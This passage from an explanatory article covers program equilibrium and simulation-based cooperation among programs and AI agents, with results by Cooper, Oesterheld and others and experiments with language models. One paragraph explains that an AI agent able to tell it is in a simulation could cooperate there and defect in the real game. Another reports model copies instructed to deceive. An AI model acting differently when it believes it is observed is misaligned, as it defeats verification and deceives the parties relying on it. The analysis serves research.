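Now suppose pirate 2 defects from that next step on. Defecting in return is useless here too, because pirate 2 is always among the first two defectors in numerical order. By the same calculation, pirate 1's program must be on an even later step with probability at least 3/4, and the argument repeats.

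Pirate 1's program is certain to be on step 1 or later, so a can start at 1. Pirate 2's program must then be on step 2 or later with probability at least 0.8, pirate 1's on step 3 or later with probability at least 0.762, and pirate 2's on step 4 or later with probability at least 0.753. These bounds never fall below 3/4. But the programs halt, so the probability of being on step t or later must approach zero as t grows. This is a contradiction, so no simulationist programs can sustain the outcome with private random numbers. Tennenholtz's programs can, because everyone cooperates with certainty and all the punishers detect a changed text at once.

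### Where private random numbers are enough

The pirates' lawyers have an effect only in pairs. In other games, the effect of each punishment doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Payoffs are *additively separable* if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma with gifts of 3, but not in the trust game, where being greedy benefits a player only if the other player sends money.

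With additively separable payoffs, average payoffs depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. Each program's own action frequencies are the same whether or not the programs share random numbers, so the match with repeated games still holds. Cooper and colleagues therefore obtain a folk theorem: uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots can sustain any payoffs that are strictly individually rational and feasible without correlation. These include the 60% deal in the prisoner's dilemma, which the original ϵGroundedπBot could not sustain.

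It also includes full cooperation in Example 1, the three-player game in which player 1 punishes by moving money between the other two. Player 1's program punishes whoever defects first, and the programs of players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, the gain is 5q. Each of the other programs catches the defection with probability at least (1−ϵ)q and takes away 3, so player 2's net gain is at most

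5q − 6(1−ϵ)q = (6ϵ−1)q,

which is negative for ϵ below 1/6. The two punishments often fall on different occasions, but their average effect is the same.

### Two players and the open questions

The trust game shows that even with two players, uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. Cooper and colleagues' example of an outcome that no simulationist programs can sustain has three players, but the arithmetic doesn't need the third. Suppose two players can each wait or grab. If both wait, each gets 1. A player who grabs alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both grab, neither gets anything. If one grabs with probability a and the other responds by grabbing with probability b, the first averages (1−b)(1+4a). To keep this average from exceeding 1, b must be at least 4a/(4a+1), so simulationist programs can't sustain mutual waiting, even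 though each player's minimax payoff is 0.

Mutual waiting is wasteful, however, because both players would do better, averaging about 1.56, if each independently grabbed with probability 3/8. The pirates' cooperation is efficient, since any other choice of strategies leaves at least one pirate worse off. The number of players may matter for efficient outcomes like this one.

Cooper and colleagues prove that their obstacle does not rule out a certain class of efficient two-player outcomes. These outcomes give both players more than their minimax payoffs, and any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player worse off. At least one player must also be worse off when the two players change strategy on separate occasions and the effects are added up. The fair outcome of the trust game belongs to this class. But the theorem shows only that suitable distributions of time steps exist for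 these outcomes. It is not known whether simulationist programs can always sustain them.

Such programs might need different distributions for different players. In the trust game, player 2's program is always on step 1 and player 1's is always on step 2. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a government and 99 citizens want to sustain a democracy in which everyone pays taxes. The government gains by becoming a dictatorship unless all the citizens respond by evading taxes, so at early steps some citizen's program must be more likely than the government's to go further. To deter a citizen who evades only on very late steps, the government's program must be more likely to get that far. These requirements conflict if every program stops with a fixed probability at each step, because whichever program is more likely to reach one late step is more likely to reach all of them. The conflict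 disappears if the government's program simulates only one time in five, while the citizens' programs always simulate but go beyond step 2 only one time in a hundred.

Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that allows such distributions and takes several independent samples of each player's action on the earlier steps. It also checks whether an unexpected action was a proper response to someone else's deviation. They conjecture which equilibria it can sustain but haven't proved it, and even if they are right, there may be equilibria that these programs can't sustain and the theorem doesn't exclude. Oesterheld told AXRP he is fairly sure that shared random numbers would give a full folk theorem for proof-based programs, probably by combining proofs with the ϵ technique, but that no paper has proved it.

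## What the results mean for cooperation between AI agents

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model interactions between AI agents that people design to act for them and whose code they publish. They could also model interactions between smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. The programs could also be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Institutions also fit to some extent, since outsiders can read the laws that bind them. On AXRP, Oesterheld gave the examples of a charity that publishes the code it uses to divide its donations and a country with a public rule against negotiating with terrorists.

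Many programs already compete for money, but usually with private code. Trading is roughly zero-sum, so a firm that published its trading program would mostly help its competitors. In auctions, the seller publishes the rules, but bidders keep their methods private. Program games are a better model of situations where both sides gain from being predictable.

### Running another agent

The theorems require more than published code, because a correlated ϵGroundedπBot has to run the other agents on inputs it chooses, including their random numbers. A language model picks each word partly at random, so a program that simulates one needs the model, its prompt and control over those random draws. A program that can query the model but can't set the draws can't run it at an earlier time step. With three or more players, the nested simulations might then never end.

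The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* states this assumption and acknowledges that it can be a problem. The assumption holds automatically in a program game, because a program has no information except its inputs. But an AI agent that can search the web or look up its own bank balance might work out which game is real, and could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

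### Agreeing on a scheme

Simulation was supposed to remove the need for players to submit identical programs. Filan objected that the correlated programs bring back some need for coordination, because players would have to choose the same source from the many public sources of random numbers and turn its numbers into time steps in the same way. Oesterheld agreed that this is a disadvantage compared with the original ϵGroundedFairBot, which needs no such agreement.

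How much a failure to agree matters depends on what the players disagree about. If they choose different values of ϵ, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond to a repeated game, because a repeated game ends for everyone at once, whereas with unequal values one program can be on its first step while another is on its third.

This can make the pirates' cooperation break down. Suppose pirate 3 uses an ϵ of 0.1, pirate 2 uses 0.4, and pirate 1 submits a program that always defects. 40% of the time, pirate 2's program cooperates without simulating anything. Pirate 3's program may detect the defection in those cases, but a single lawyer has no effect, so pirate 1 gets 14. Otherwise pirates 2 and 3 both hire lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 9. Pirate 1 therefore gets 11 on average, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If pirates 2 and 3 had both used 0.1, the average would have been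 9.5.

Using different sources of random numbers is worse. The programs still halt as usual, but the players are back in the setting with private random numbers, where no simulationist programs can sustain the pirates' cooperation. During the interview, Oesterheld said that the programs would stop at the point where both sequences had a number below ϵ, but he later corrected this in a note in the transcript.

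Still, the players have to agree on much less than a whole program. A published standard could fix the source, the value of ϵ and the order in which programs remove numbers, and each player could write the rest independently.

But a standard would not settle which outcome the players should aim for. The folk theorem allows a great many, and Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about that because some are terrible for somebody. For example, pirates 1 and 2 could both defect on 95% of time steps, with everyone cooperating on the rest. Pirate 3 would average half a gold piece, which is still above the minimax payoff of 0, so suitable programs can sustain this outcome too. If each player's program punishes departures from a different outcome, the players may all end up punishing one another. Oesterheld expects players to act as people do in repeated dealings, aiming for some compromise and punishing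 the others a little if they aim for a different one. This is plausible, but the theorems don't show that players would behave this way.

### Making shared random numbers

The players may not need a public source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player choose a random string of k bits, called a seed, and include it in the submitted program. The programs then combine the seeds using XOR, which gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of the seeds have a 1. For example, combining 0110, 1100 and 0101 gives 1111. Each program feeds the result into the same pseudorandom number generator, so they all get the same sequence.

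No player can steer the result as long as the others choose their seeds uniformly at random, because every combined string remains equally likely whatever seed that player picks. The players must choose without seeing one another's seeds, since otherwise the last to choose could pick the result. They also have to agree on where to put the seed, because the programs must read it from one another's code.

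k bits can produce only 2ᵏ different sequences, so there is a latest possible time step. This is a weakness because a program that knew it was on that step would know that it was not in a simulation and could defect safely. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could then fail at every step. If every program defects on the last step whatever happened before, nothing deters defection on the step before that, and so on back to the first.

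Cooper and colleagues hope that a large k makes it impractical to find the last step, since a player would have to go through all the possible sequences, and with 128 bits there are about 3 × 10³⁸. At ϵ = 0.1, the longest sequence would probably have about 840 steps, and the real game almost never gets that far. The gain from defecting only on the last step goes to zero as k grows. They leave a proper analysis to future work.

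### Letting a device do the simulating

Agents also do not need to agree on a scheme if the environment provides it. The joint simulation device of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer shows the agents a simulation of their whole interaction before they act, so they do not need to choose an ϵ or pass along random numbers.

A single simulation would not be enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated agents have no simulation device of their own, then any agent that sees a simulation knows that it is in the real game. Both agents then defect, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts. So the simulated agents get a device too, and each device has some chance, say 1%, of refusing to simulate. An agent might then see 50 nested simulations and still not know whether another agent is watching it.

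The same uncertainty deters the pirates, and it leads to the same excess of equilibria. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives the example of an agent that demands to defect while its partner cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10, and threatens to defect forever if the partner refuses.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs conditionally commit to disclosing private information. They use their shared random device only to coordinate when they stop simulating. Each program simulates each opponent once, then either plays the agreed strategy or punishes any program that departed from it.

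One simulation is enough because the programs return their probabilities rather than single actions. In the deal where player 1 cooperates 60% of the time, player 2's program would receive the 60% directly. A correlated ϵGroundedπBot has to check a sequence of single actions instead. It can be used more widely because many AI agents can't report the probability that they will take a given action, but anyone who can run them can observe what they do.

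Simulation is simpler when it goes only one way. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier model by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff. As in the trust game, the simulated player runs no simulations, so there is no endless chain of them to prevent. But in the pirates' game, any of the three players might defect, so one-way simulation would leave someone free to defect.

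### What "robust" means

*Robust program equilibrium*, the paper in which Oesterheld introduced ϵGroundedFairBot, does not formally define robustness, and neither does the later work. When he and his co-authors presented their results at AAAI, a game theorist told them that this was strange. "Robust program equilibrium" is not among game theory's precise concepts for equilibria that survive small mistakes.

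Oesterheld told Filan that, intuitively, a harmless change to a program should not ruin the outcome. But if a program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, it is hard to say whether the change is harmless or how much the other programs should punish it. The answer probably depends on the game.

Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs halt against a wide range of others, and that rewriting a program without changing what it returns makes no difference to them. But a mistake in behaviour can end cooperation. Suppose a bug makes pirate 1's program hire a lawyer on step 1. The other programs treat anything except cooperation as a deviation, so they hire lawyers from step 2 on, and everyone gets 9 instead of 10. The programs still form an equilibrium, because that requires only that nobody can gain by switching programs. A more forgiving policy could return to cooperation after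 a while, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour such a policy.

### Programs that always cooperate

ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate. Oesterheld thinks how bad this is depends on where the opponent came from. Nobody should cooperate with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. In a tournament, he would guess that about 30% of the programs do nothing useful, and he would try to exploit them. If the opponent's author had published papers on program equilibrium, Oesterheld would suspect a trap.

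In a repeated game, a player can defect once to see whether the opponent retaliates. A program game doesn't allow this test because each program acts only once. One could instead modify ϵGroundedFairBot to defect against any program that never looks at its opponent's code. Oesterheld thinks such modifications would help in a tournament but finds them unsatisfying because each one detects only a particular kind of naive program.

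PrudentBot, a proof-based program from the paper by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. ϵGroundedFairBot fails this test because it cooperates with probability ϵ even against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's 2022 note relaxes the second condition, so that the opponent only has to defect with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1−ϵ. At ϵ = 0.05, they cooperate if θ is 90%. If θ is 99%, PrudentBot defects, and ϵGroundedFairBot then defects 95% of the time. A smaller ϵ requires more simulations but allows cooperation with versions of PrudentBot that have a higher θ.

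The simpler proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, needs no adjustment. Call it P, and let F be ϵGroundedFairBot. The argument has four steps:

1. If there is a proof that F cooperates, P cooperates, because that is P's rule.
2. If P cooperates, F cooperates, because F either copies P or cooperates under its ϵ clause.
3. So if there is a proof that F cooperates, F does cooperate, and this whole statement is itself provable.
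4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a statement of the form "if X is provable, then X is true" is provable, X is provable as well. So there is a proof that F cooperates.

P finds the proof and cooperates, and F copies P's move. Oesterheld explains this by comparing playing against ϵGroundedFairBot to playing against a copy of oneself. Players who write their programs separately can therefore choose different methods and still cooperate, at least in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which is the only game the note covers.

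### Experiments with language models

Researchers have recently begun to test how language models write and read programs for such games. None of the experiments below uses ϵGroundedπBots or lets programs decide by running one another's code, so they provide only indirect evidence about the theory.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. The models did worse on programs that use random numbers, as every ϵGroundedπBot does. Simulation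 has the advantage that a program can run its opponent without understanding the code.

They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received the opponent's code as input and played 10 rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each copy could then read its opponent's last program and write a new one, for 10 versions in all. Some copies were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

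The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which makes sense because a program in a 10-round game can respond to what its opponent has already done. So the cooperation may come more from repetition than from open code. The authors also simulated how the three types would spread in a population where more successful types grew. The plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game, while either the honest or the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. The authors call the results approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program, and this test included only three types.

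In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues have a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's code in response to the other's, using the resulting payoffs and software tests as feedback. They report that this solves several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. The players in such tasks mostly want the same thing, so the results provide little evidence about whether programs can deter a player who gains by defecting.

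Current language models rarely cooperate without a mechanism that supports it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all the modern models they tested defected in one-shot social dilemmas. They also tested repeated play, reputations, a mediator that acts for the players, and contracts with payments attached. In theory, all four can sustain cooperation, but contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation through repetition fell sharply when the models faced changing partners. A folk theorem for program games is therefore weak evidence about how language models would play them.

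Oesterheld doubts that agents will usually see each other's full code, and suspects that seeing less might leave fewer bad equilibria. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where each model learns only how similar the other player is. Similarity is measured by b, the probability that if one player changed strategy, the other would make the same change. In the prisoner's dilemma with gifts of 3, a player who stops giving gains 1 but expects to lose 3b. If b is above 1/3, mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection is not.

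In the experiment, nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after reading a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Some models also responded to scores that were pure noise. A model that trusts a similarity score relies on whoever calculated it, whereas a simulation at least shows what the other program does on a given input.
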